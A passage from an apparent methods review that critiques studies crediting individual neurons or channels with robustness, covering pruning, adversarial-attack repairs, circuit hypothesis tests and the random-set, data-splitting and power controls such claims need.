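The new layer kept some mixed neurons. A ranking that sorts neurons into good and bad cannot classify these correctly, because their role depends on the image. Removing a mixed neuron would reduce the influence of the patch in some photographs and discard information about the lesion in others.

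Le and colleagues made this classification by inspecting activation maps, which they caution may be inaccurate. They did not ablate the neurons one at a time. Even a zero weight in the new layer does not necessarily mean that a neuron is useless, because a regression that favours few inputs may drop a useful neuron when another carries the same information.

### Pruning weights instead of neurons

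The same three researchers later developed PRUSC, which looks for a part of the network that doesn't depend on spurious features. PRUSC masks individual weights, so its unit is much smaller than a neuron. It needs no labels for the spurious feature, because images that share such a feature tend to lie close together in the network's last hidden layer. The method has three steps:

1. Sort the training images into clusters by their activations in that layer, and choose a subset with equal numbers from each class.
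2. Keep the weights fixed and learn which of them to remove. The training rewards masks that bring images of the same class but different clusters closer together, and that separate images within a cluster.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the chosen subset.

With about half the weights removed, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, from 34.4% to 75.1% on the skin photographs, and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only features that reliably determine the class.

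Their tests of the separate steps, on CelebA with a smaller network, don't support so strong a conclusion.

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.5% |
| PRUSC's subnetwork, without fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Whole network, fine-tuned on the chosen subset | 78.9% |
| Subnetwork from ordinary pruning, fine-tuned | 41.8% |
| PRUSC's subnetwork, fine-tuned | 89.6% |

Removing the weights did not improve robustness by itself. Fine-tuning on balanced data produced most of the gain, and did so in the intact network too. The last two rows are still good evidence that the choice of which weights to remove matters, because the same fine-tuning failed after a different kind of pruning. You et al. report no comparison of this kind for their channels. But PRUSC removes about half of a network's weights, so its success can't show that a few neurons are responsible.

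### "Fishing" neurons in a satellite classifier

A neuron's label may suggest a cause even when the network doesn't use the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automatic method for labelling channels. One model captions the images that activate a channel most, and a language model summarises the captions as possible descriptions. An image generator then draws new pictures for each description, and the method chooses between descriptions partly by how strongly their pictures activate the channel.

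They applied it to a ResNet-50 that sorts EuroSAT satellite images into ten types of land cover. In the last group of layers, 853 of the 2,048 channels (41.65%) had labels related to fishing, and 609 (29.74%) had labels related to pink or purple. Neither kind of label seems relevant to land cover, so both groups of channels may represent spurious features.

Removing all the "fishing" channels left overall accuracy at 95.26% and did not change accuracy on any of the ten classes. Removing the "pink/purple" channels lowered overall accuracy to 24.33% and accuracy on six classes to zero. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing channels are irrelevant to the task and that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the affected classes.

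The first conclusion is sound for this test set. The most likely explanation is that these channels barely activate on satellite images. The method also used ordinary photographs to label each channel, and some of those photographs may well show fishing.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. Removing 609 channels may simply have broken the classifier, and the table includes no random set of 609 for comparison. The same paper reports such a comparison for a different satellite model, in which removing a random half of one layer lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 47.0% when the final classifier was kept fixed. Removing many channels can therefore cause large losses however the channels are labelled. Even a loss specific to the pink and purple channels would show only that the network uses them. To show that the colours are spurious, Bai and colleagues would need satellite images in which the usual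 link between colour and land type no longer holds.

### Repairing a face classifier

Ghorbani and Zou tried to repair networks by removing the channels they had identified, using their Shapley scores, as causes of failure. The first network classified faces as female or male. It was trained on CelebA and reached 98.0% accuracy on test photographs from that collection, but did much worse on PPB, which has equal numbers of black and white women and men.

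Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the network's channels on half of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) images, mean-ablated the ones that lowered accuracy most, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell only slightly. Choosing the channels by conductance instead, and removing 105 of them, raised the PPB average to only 88.7%.

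This is some of the best evidence that changing selected neurons can be enough to improve performance on shifted data. The test images were not used to choose the channels, and the better result came with fewer channels removed.

However, part of the effect appears to have been a threshold shift. If the four groups are equally large, an average gain of 6.8 points means that their gains add up to 27.2 points, which is how much Black women alone gained. Ghorbani and Zou report that white women also improved substantially, so the two groups of men must together have lost about as much as white women gained. Moving the network's threshold towards "female" would also help women at the expense of men. A useful control would leave all the channels in place and adjust only the threshold, using the same half of the PPB images.

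### Removing channels that an attack exploits

For the second repair, Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with adversarial images, adjusting the pixels in 30 small steps to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer. They scored each channel by its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the top 16 channels cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. Ranking channels by conductance instead required removing 20 for the same effect and left accuracy on unaltered images at 53.2%.

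The near-perfect defence holds only against the original attack, which did not take the removal into account. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the removal can design a new attack that works. The original attack therefore worked partly through the 16 channels, but the network is still vulnerable without them. Removing them also reduced the success of attacks designed on other networks by 37% on average.

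The paper shows that removing 20 random channels doesn't affect ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't report the attack success rate after random removals. This control matters because adversarial images rely on a precise combination of small changes, so some of them might stop working after any of many different edits to the network.

### Neurons that change most under attack

Another way to look for vulnerable neurons is to measure which ones react most to an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of channel $m$ as

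$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert a_m(x_i) - a_m(x_i')\rVert_1}{d_m},$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $x_i'$ is its adversarial version, $a_m$ is the channel's grid of activations and $d_m$ is the number of positions in the grid. If a channel's activations change by 0.3 on average when the attack is added, its sensitivity is 0.3.

They tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by a factor $\beta$ below 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of insensitive channels and averaged the results over three random draws. At $\beta = 0.95$, both networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the one with weakened sensitive channels resisted attacks slightly better. At lower values, the control network resisted attacks better. By about $\beta = 0.7$, the accuracy of the network with weakened sensitive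 channels had collapsed on unaltered images, while the control network could still classify them.

The most sensitive channels therefore carry information the network needs, and weakening them helps only within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these channels are responsible for both accuracy and robustness. The control doesn't quite establish this, because the score measures absolute change and so tends to be higher for very active channels, which also cause the most disruption when weakened.

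Zhang and colleagues also examined a network trained on adversarial images. Its accuracy under a strong attack was 37.2%, compared with 0.1% after ordinary training. Sensitivity was lower across all its channels, including those outside the top 10%. If this training produces robustness by lowering sensitivity, it seems to do so across the whole network.

### One neuron to fool them all

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measure sensitivity in the opposite direction, by how little a neuron has to change before the answer does. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the smallest change that brings a rival class $c$ level with the correct class $y$ is

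$$\Delta_i = \frac{l_y - l_c}{w_{i,c} - w_{i,y}},$$

where $l$ is the network's score for a class and $w_{i,c}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to class $c$. If the correct class leads by 2 and the neuron's weight to the rival is larger by 0.5, raising the neuron by 4 produces a tie. A small $\Delta$ means a sensitive neuron.

They then chose the most sensitive neuron for each image and searched for a small pixel change that would make the network's output match what it would be if only that neuron had changed by $\Delta$. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this succeeded for 98.1% of images, compared with 99.9% for a standard attack on the whole network. On CIFAR-10, one neuron was enough for 34.1% of images, and trying 16 neurons separately raised the figure to 99.9%.

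The attack changes pixels and doesn't hold the other neurons fixed, so it can succeed through any of them. These results therefore don't prove that single neurons cause adversarial vulnerability. Some neurons in this layer hardly vary across the whole dataset and probably can't change by their $\Delta$ in response to any image, yet attacks aimed at them often worked.

Removing neurons is a more direct test of whether they cause failure. Suri and Evans pruned sensitive neurons hoping to make networks more robust, but no amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, while removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. In these networks, the score identified neurons worth keeping rather than neurons that made the network less robust.

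Suri and Evans had more success with a training penalty that discourages the network from relying heavily on any single neuron. On CIFAR-10, it cut the standard attack's success rate from 99.9% to 49.5% when the change to each pixel was limited, and accuracy on ordinary images was almost unchanged at 92.9%. But when they tried 16 single-neuron attacks on the new network, they succeeded 66.9% of the time, so the standard attack's success rate understates how vulnerable the network is. They also found that adversarial images made for an ordinarily trained network had a high success rate against the new one.

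## Experiments needed before neurons are called causes of robustness

Studies that credit or blame particular neurons tend to leave out the same few controls, often including a comparison with random channels.

Suppose the claim is that 20 of a bird classifier's 10,000 channels make it robust to a shift from usual to unusual backgrounds. A complete test of this claim has eight steps.

| Step | False conclusion that it rules out |
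|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the metric in advance | The channels passed a fair test, when the researcher tried many tests and kept the best result |
| 2. Select channels on some images and test them on others | The channels matter, when they only had lucky scores |
| 3. Remove random channels as well | These channels are special, when removing others would do the same |
| 4. Replace the channels' values with values from similar images | The channels carry information about the image, when the network only needs a constant from them |
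| 5. Repeat with fewer and with more channels | These 20 are the whole mechanism, when they are the top of a long list |
| 6. Remove the channels, then transplant them | The channels can supply robustness, when the network merely does worse without them |
| 7. Repeat on a shift that played no part in the selection | The channels help with new backgrounds in general, when they help only with the ones used to choose them |
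| 8. Repeat on networks from other training runs | Such classifiers become robust in this way, when one training run happened to produce it |

### Fixing the claim and the metric

Before looking at any test results, the researcher writes down the network, the shift, the number of channels, the replacement values, the metric and the smallest effect worth reporting. Four replacement values, five channel counts and five metrics would give 100 versions of the test, and about five of them would be significant at the 5% level even if the channels had no effect.

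*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention in Geneformer, a gene-activity model, predicts which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene. Attention in layer 13, which was chosen in advance using separate data from brain tissue, did no better on the main data than a simple correlation between genes. A search over all 18 layers then found a small advantage for layer 15, but it reversed in experiments that activated genes instead of suppressing them.

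The metric has to separate a robustness effect from general damage. One way is to compare the 20 channels with random sets that do equal harm on the original images. If $D_T(N)$ is the accuracy lost on shifted images after removing the chosen set $N$, the excess loss is

$$E = D_T(N) - D_T(R),$$

where $R$ stands for random sets that cost as much accuracy on the original images as $N$ does.

For example, removing the 20 chosen channels might lower accuracy by 1 point on original images and 6 points on shifted ones. Removing 20 random channels might barely lower accuracy on either, so comparing the two would attribute nearly all 6 points to the chosen channels. If it takes 300 random channels to match the 1-point loss on original images, and removing them lowers accuracy on shifted images by 3 points, the excess loss from removing the chosen channels is 3 points.

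### Why the top scores are too high

Suppose none of the 10,000 channels has any real effect. A researcher removes each one in turn and tests the network on 1,000 images. Each removal switches about ten answers between right and wrong, in random directions. The net change in the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ images, or 0.32 percentage points of accuracy.

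The top 20 channels are the top 0.2%. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score in that group is

$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(2.88)}{0.002} \approx 3.17\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and 2.88 is the cut-off for the top 0.2%. Each of the 20 channels therefore appears to be worth about 1 point of accuracy. Adding up their scores would predict a loss of 20 points from removing channels that do nothing. On new images, their average effect would be zero.

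Using 100,000 images would only shrink the illusion to 0.1 points per channel. Scoring channels by the difference between two datasets makes it larger. With 1,000 images in each dataset, the top 20 channels would each appear to be worth about 1.4 points.

Even when channels have real effects, the top channels' scores tend to be too large. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with the same variance as the noise, the top channels' true effects are on average half their scores.

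The remedy is to choose the channels on one set of images and measure their effect on another. All versions of one photograph must go into the same set, or the test images will not be new. Tuning anything else, such as the group size, requires a third set.

Testing the 20 channels as one group on new images also avoids a multiple-testing problem. At the 5% level, separate tests of 10,000 useless channels would produce about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so a single channel would need an effect of about 4.6 standard deviations, or 1.4 points in this example, to count as significant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) urges statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons.

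### How many images the test needs

The intact and altered networks classify the same images, so only the images on which one is right and the other wrong provide evidence of a difference. Let $p$ be the share of such images and $d$ the net change in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level (80% power), the number of images is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

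With $p = 0.06$ and $d = 0.02$, this gives about 1,200 images. On average, 48 answers would go from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. Without pairing, comparing 75% with 73% accuracy on two independent sets of images would take about 7,500 images in each set.

Measuring a robustness effect takes more data because it requires comparing two losses. It takes about 2,300 original and 2,300 shifted images to show that the loss is 2 percentage points larger on the shifted images, if 6% of answers change in each set.

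Small groups severely limit what these experiments can detect. With the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, the smallest statistically significant change is six images, or 10.7 points, and only if no image changes in the opposite direction. When You and colleagues zeroed the channels with the largest weights, the largest change they found in this group was also 10.7 points, and they had examined several groups and numbers of channels.

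### Random channels and channels chosen for something else

Each random set should have the same number of neurons as the chosen set and the same distribution over layers. If $b$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, so the smallest possible value is 0.05 with 19 random sets and 0.01 with 99.

Comparing against the removal of random heads can overturn an explanation. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known relationships between genes. Removing the top 50 barely changed how well the model predicted which genes respond, with a score of 0.701 instead of 0.704 (0.5 is guessing). Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. A failed intervention doesn't explain the lack of damage, because removing top-ranked heads changed the model's raw output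 scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

A harder comparison uses neurons that scored highly for a different purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports such a test on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models with up to 4 billion weights. The procedure was:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, list the 10% of hidden units with the highest scores.
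2. Keep the units that appear on at least half of these lists as the task's set.
3. Remove the set and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.
4. Do the same with the other five tasks' sets and with random sets of the same size.

The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own set minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' sets. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task's set instead of a random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy. The experiments also covered larger units (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks). In each cell below, the first figure comes from a version of integrated gradients and the second from relevance patching, a method related to LRP.

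| Measure | Hidden units | Heads and blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that the task's set covers (median) | 3.9%, 4.5% | 88.6%, 78.4% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 29.4, 26.8 | 0.7, 5.4 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 36.1, 30.7 | 1.6, 6.9 |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.11 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.14 |

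The hidden units were specific to their task, but the larger units mostly were not. With integrated gradients, removing another task's heads and blocks did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Both did far more damage than removing random ones, so a random control alone would have missed this lack of specificity. For the bird classifier, the equivalent of removing another task's units is to remove the 20 channels that score highest for accuracy on original images.

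Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation. The means came from altered versions of the target task's own prompts, so the loss of a constant does not fully explain the damage, although it did for the twelve neurons that Yavuz selected for questions about capital cities. The bird test needs a similar content-matched control, in which each of the 20 channels takes its value from another shifted image of the same kind of bird.

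Coverage was low, so a set can be important for a task on average and still contain few of the neurons that score highly on a particular example. The long lists may explain part of the low coverage, since 10% of the hidden units is at least 22,900 neurons, many of which may hardly matter. But coverage was much lower for hidden units than for larger units at every list length tested. The name-copying task was one clear exception to the specificity result, because removing the task's own hidden units did not affect accuracy.

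### Group size, removal and transplant

Repeating the test with 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 channels shows whether 20 is a natural cutoff. If the excess loss levels off at about 20, the list is reasonably complete. If it keeps growing, the 20 channels are only the most visible part of a larger set. A loss that first appears at 100 channels suggests redundancy, or individual effects too small to measure. The researcher should still base the verdict on the size fixed in advance.

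Copying the 20 channels' activations from a robust network into a fragile one tests whether they can make another network more robust, which removing them can't show. The two networks must have matching channels, such as a robust network and a fine-tuned copy that has lost some robustness. The researcher runs both on the same shifted image and replaces the fragile copy's activations in those channels with the robust network's. If this raises accuracy on shifted images more than copying 20 random channels does, the chosen channels are sufficient to improve it. Copying activations from the fragile network into the robust one tests whether the robust network depends on these channels.

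For image corruptions, one network is enough because each photograph has a clean and a corrupted version. Researchers can test whether the failure passes through the 20 channels by running the network on the corrupted image and replacing those channels' activations with their values from the clean image.

The researcher should also check the software by writing the channels' own values back in and confirming that the original output returns. A transplant may produce the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use, a risk that Grant and colleagues describe.

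### Formal tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned some of these comparisons into statistical tests. Their unit is a connection between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone outperforms the whole model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
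- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the original model's.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit matters as little as one added at random.

Two easier tests compare the circuit with random circuits. One checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better, and the other checks whether removing it does more harm. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to support the conclusion, at the 5% level, that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits.

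Two circuits programmers had built into small models passed all three strict tests, but none of the four circuits researchers had discovered in trained models did. The induction circuit, which repeats earlier text, passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. GPT-2 small's circuits for copying names and comparing years passed none of the tests. About 20% of the connections in the name-copying circuit and half of those in the year circuit were unnecessary. All four discovered circuits still reproduced their models' behaviour much better than random circuits of similar size.

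A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to show a difference, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this risk. The bird test has the same problem if the claim is that removing the channels leaves accuracy on original images intact. That claim requires a confidence interval that lies entirely within a tolerance fixed in advance, not just a non-significant loss. If 6% of answers change, an interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point requires about 2,300 images.

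These tests take the circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuit depends on the examples used to find it. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset and measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 across three language models and three tasks. For two lists of 20 channels, that would mean sharing about 14. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8, or about 18 shared channels out of 20.

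One response is to keep only the neurons that survive resampling. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, did this for 3,840 channels of an image classifier, ResNet-101:

1. Take 50 photographs of one class and randomly delete about 60% of them.
2. Select the top-scoring channels using the photographs that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a channel only if the evidence shows that more than 95% of such selections would include it, after a Bonferroni correction for all 3,840 channels.

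At 99.9% confidence, adding, deleting or swapping one photograph provably would not change the decision about any channel this procedure keeps. The procedure took only 2.4 times as long as a single selection because the program could reuse each photograph's scores.

Anani and colleagues also tested the stable channels under distribution shift, using the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The intact network was right 7% of the time. With only the stable channels left on, accuracy was 94%, compared with 60% for an ordinary selection. However, they tested each class's channels only on images of that class. A network reduced to its "crocodile" channels might label almost every image a crocodile, and would then score close to 100% on crocodiles. The result therefore doesn't show that these channels make the classifier robust. Their test on ordinary images also reused the photographs they had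 used to select the channels.

### Other shifts and other networks

With the Waterbirds dataset, a researcher could select channels using ocean and bamboo backgrounds, then test them on lakes and broadleaf forest. If the channels also helped there, that would show they help with changed backgrounds more generally. Testing them on blurred or noisy images would show whether their effect extends beyond backgrounds.

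*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) is the closest published test of this kind. Wang, Hu and Jiang tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on answering questions, reading text in pictures, writing captions and matching images to text. They used 7,000 images to choose hidden units, 2,000 to tune the intervention and 3,000 to test it. Masking the top 1% of hidden units lowered performance by an average of 18% in LLaVA and 22% in Qwen, compared with 1% and 2% for random units.

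Wang and colleagues then multiplied the activations of some of these units by learned scaling factors and tested the models on three other image collections. They used the same units throughout. In one version they also kept the same scaling factors, and in another they relearned the factors on 20% of the new data and tested on the other 80%. The table gives average performance over the four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

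| Model | Unmodified | Chosen units, original factors | Chosen units, relearned factors | Random units, relearned factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.526 | 0.510 |
| Qwen | 0.570 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.570 |

The choice of units mattered, because relearning factors for random units produced no improvement. But about two thirds of the improvement appeared only after the factors were relearned on some of the new data. The gains with the original factors were small, and that version had no random-unit control.

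Wang and colleagues have good evidence that these units are sufficient to improve performance on unfamiliar datasets, but no evidence that they cause robustness. The same method had raised performance on the original data by 0.022 and 0.014, about five times its gain on the new data without relearning, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data grew.

Repeating the test on other networks means repeating the whole procedure, including the channel selection, because a list of channels can't carry over to a separately trained network. Each network counts as one replication, so testing five networks on 1,200 images each gives five independent results about training, not 6,000. If the researcher fixed the expected direction in advance, an effect in that direction in all five networks has a p-value of $1/32$, or about 0.03.

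Anani and colleagues found that their lists were nearly identical across 40 random seeds, but those seeds only changed which photographs the program deleted. All 40 lists came from the same trained network.

### From results to a verdict

The results of the bird test might look like this, with an excess loss of 3 points as before:

| Test | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets with equal damage on original images | 97 of 99 cost less accuracy on shifted images | General damage is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03) |
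| Values from similar images | Excess loss of 2.6 points | The network uses what the channels register about each image |
| Group size | Excess loss of 0.4 points for 5 channels and 3.2 for 100 | Twenty channels account for most of the effect |
| Transplant into a fragile copy | No change | The channels are not sufficient in that copy |
| New backgrounds | Excess loss of 2.2 points | The effect is not limited to the first backgrounds |
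| Five other training runs | Clear effect in two | The result depends on the training run |

The results support the conclusion that this network needs these 20 channels for part of its robustness to changed backgrounds. They don't establish that the channels alone make it robust, or that other classifiers of this design work the same way.

Different results support different claims:

| Claim about the channels | Evidence that earns it |
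|---|---|
| Correlated with robustness | Their behaviour goes with effective robustness across many networks |
| Useful for predicting robustness | They improve predictions for new networks beyond what ordinary accuracy provides |
| Sufficient to change it | Changing only these channels alters shifted performance more than the same change to random channels |
| Necessary for it | Removing their information costs more shifted accuracy than equally damaging random removals |
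| Specific to it | Removal has little effect on original images, and channels chosen for ordinary accuracy don't have the same effect |
| Stable across shifts and seeds | The whole procedure gives the same result on new shifts and in new training runs |

These six claims can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, since channels can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Researchers who claim specificity or stability also have to state which effect is specific or stable.

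The CLIP outlier features that Crabbé and colleagues found belong in the first row. Moving them to the second would require showing that they add something to simpler measures. Kendiukhov ran this kind of check on Geneformer. Attention scored 0.70 at predicting which genes would respond, while a simpler measure, how much each gene's activity varies between cells, scored 0.88. Adding attention to three such simple measures did not improve the prediction.

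Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier belongs in the third row if the claim is about accuracy on the new faces. The experiment would need a control for a shifted threshold to support a claim about what the removed channels represent.

### Whether the standard is too costly

Most of the eight steps take little compute. Testing two kinds of random set 99 times each, along with the other replacements and group sizes, takes perhaps 250 passes over the test images, whereas ranking 10,000 channels by single ablation takes 10,000. Fixing the claim in advance takes no compute, and splitting the data only reduces precision somewhat.

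Collecting new shifted data and training new networks require the most resources. Retraining a bird classifier on Waterbirds is feasible, but retraining a large language model several times usually isn't. When retraining isn't feasible, the researcher can limit the claim to the one network studied. Leaving out the random controls is harder to excuse, because even that limited claim has little support without them.

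The more serious objection is that true claims will often fail. If a claim must pass five independent tests, each with 80% power, a true claim passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 95% increases this to 77%, but it increases the number of images needed to detect the 2-point change from about 1,200 to 1,940. Redundant channels can also fail the necessity test even though the network uses them. When a claim fails a test, researchers should therefore drop that claim, but they shouldn't conclude that the channels do nothing.

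Repairing a network requires less evidence than explaining its robustness. An engineer who wants better accuracy on unusual backgrounds needs to choose the channels on one set of images and measure the improvement on another, check for harm to other groups, and test a new shift if the repaired network will face one. The engineer can skip the content-matched control, the tests of necessity and the other training runs. For repair, it doesn't matter whether the channels carried information about backgrounds or a harmful constant. The most important comparison is with simpler repairs, such as moving the threshold or refitting the last layer on the same images.
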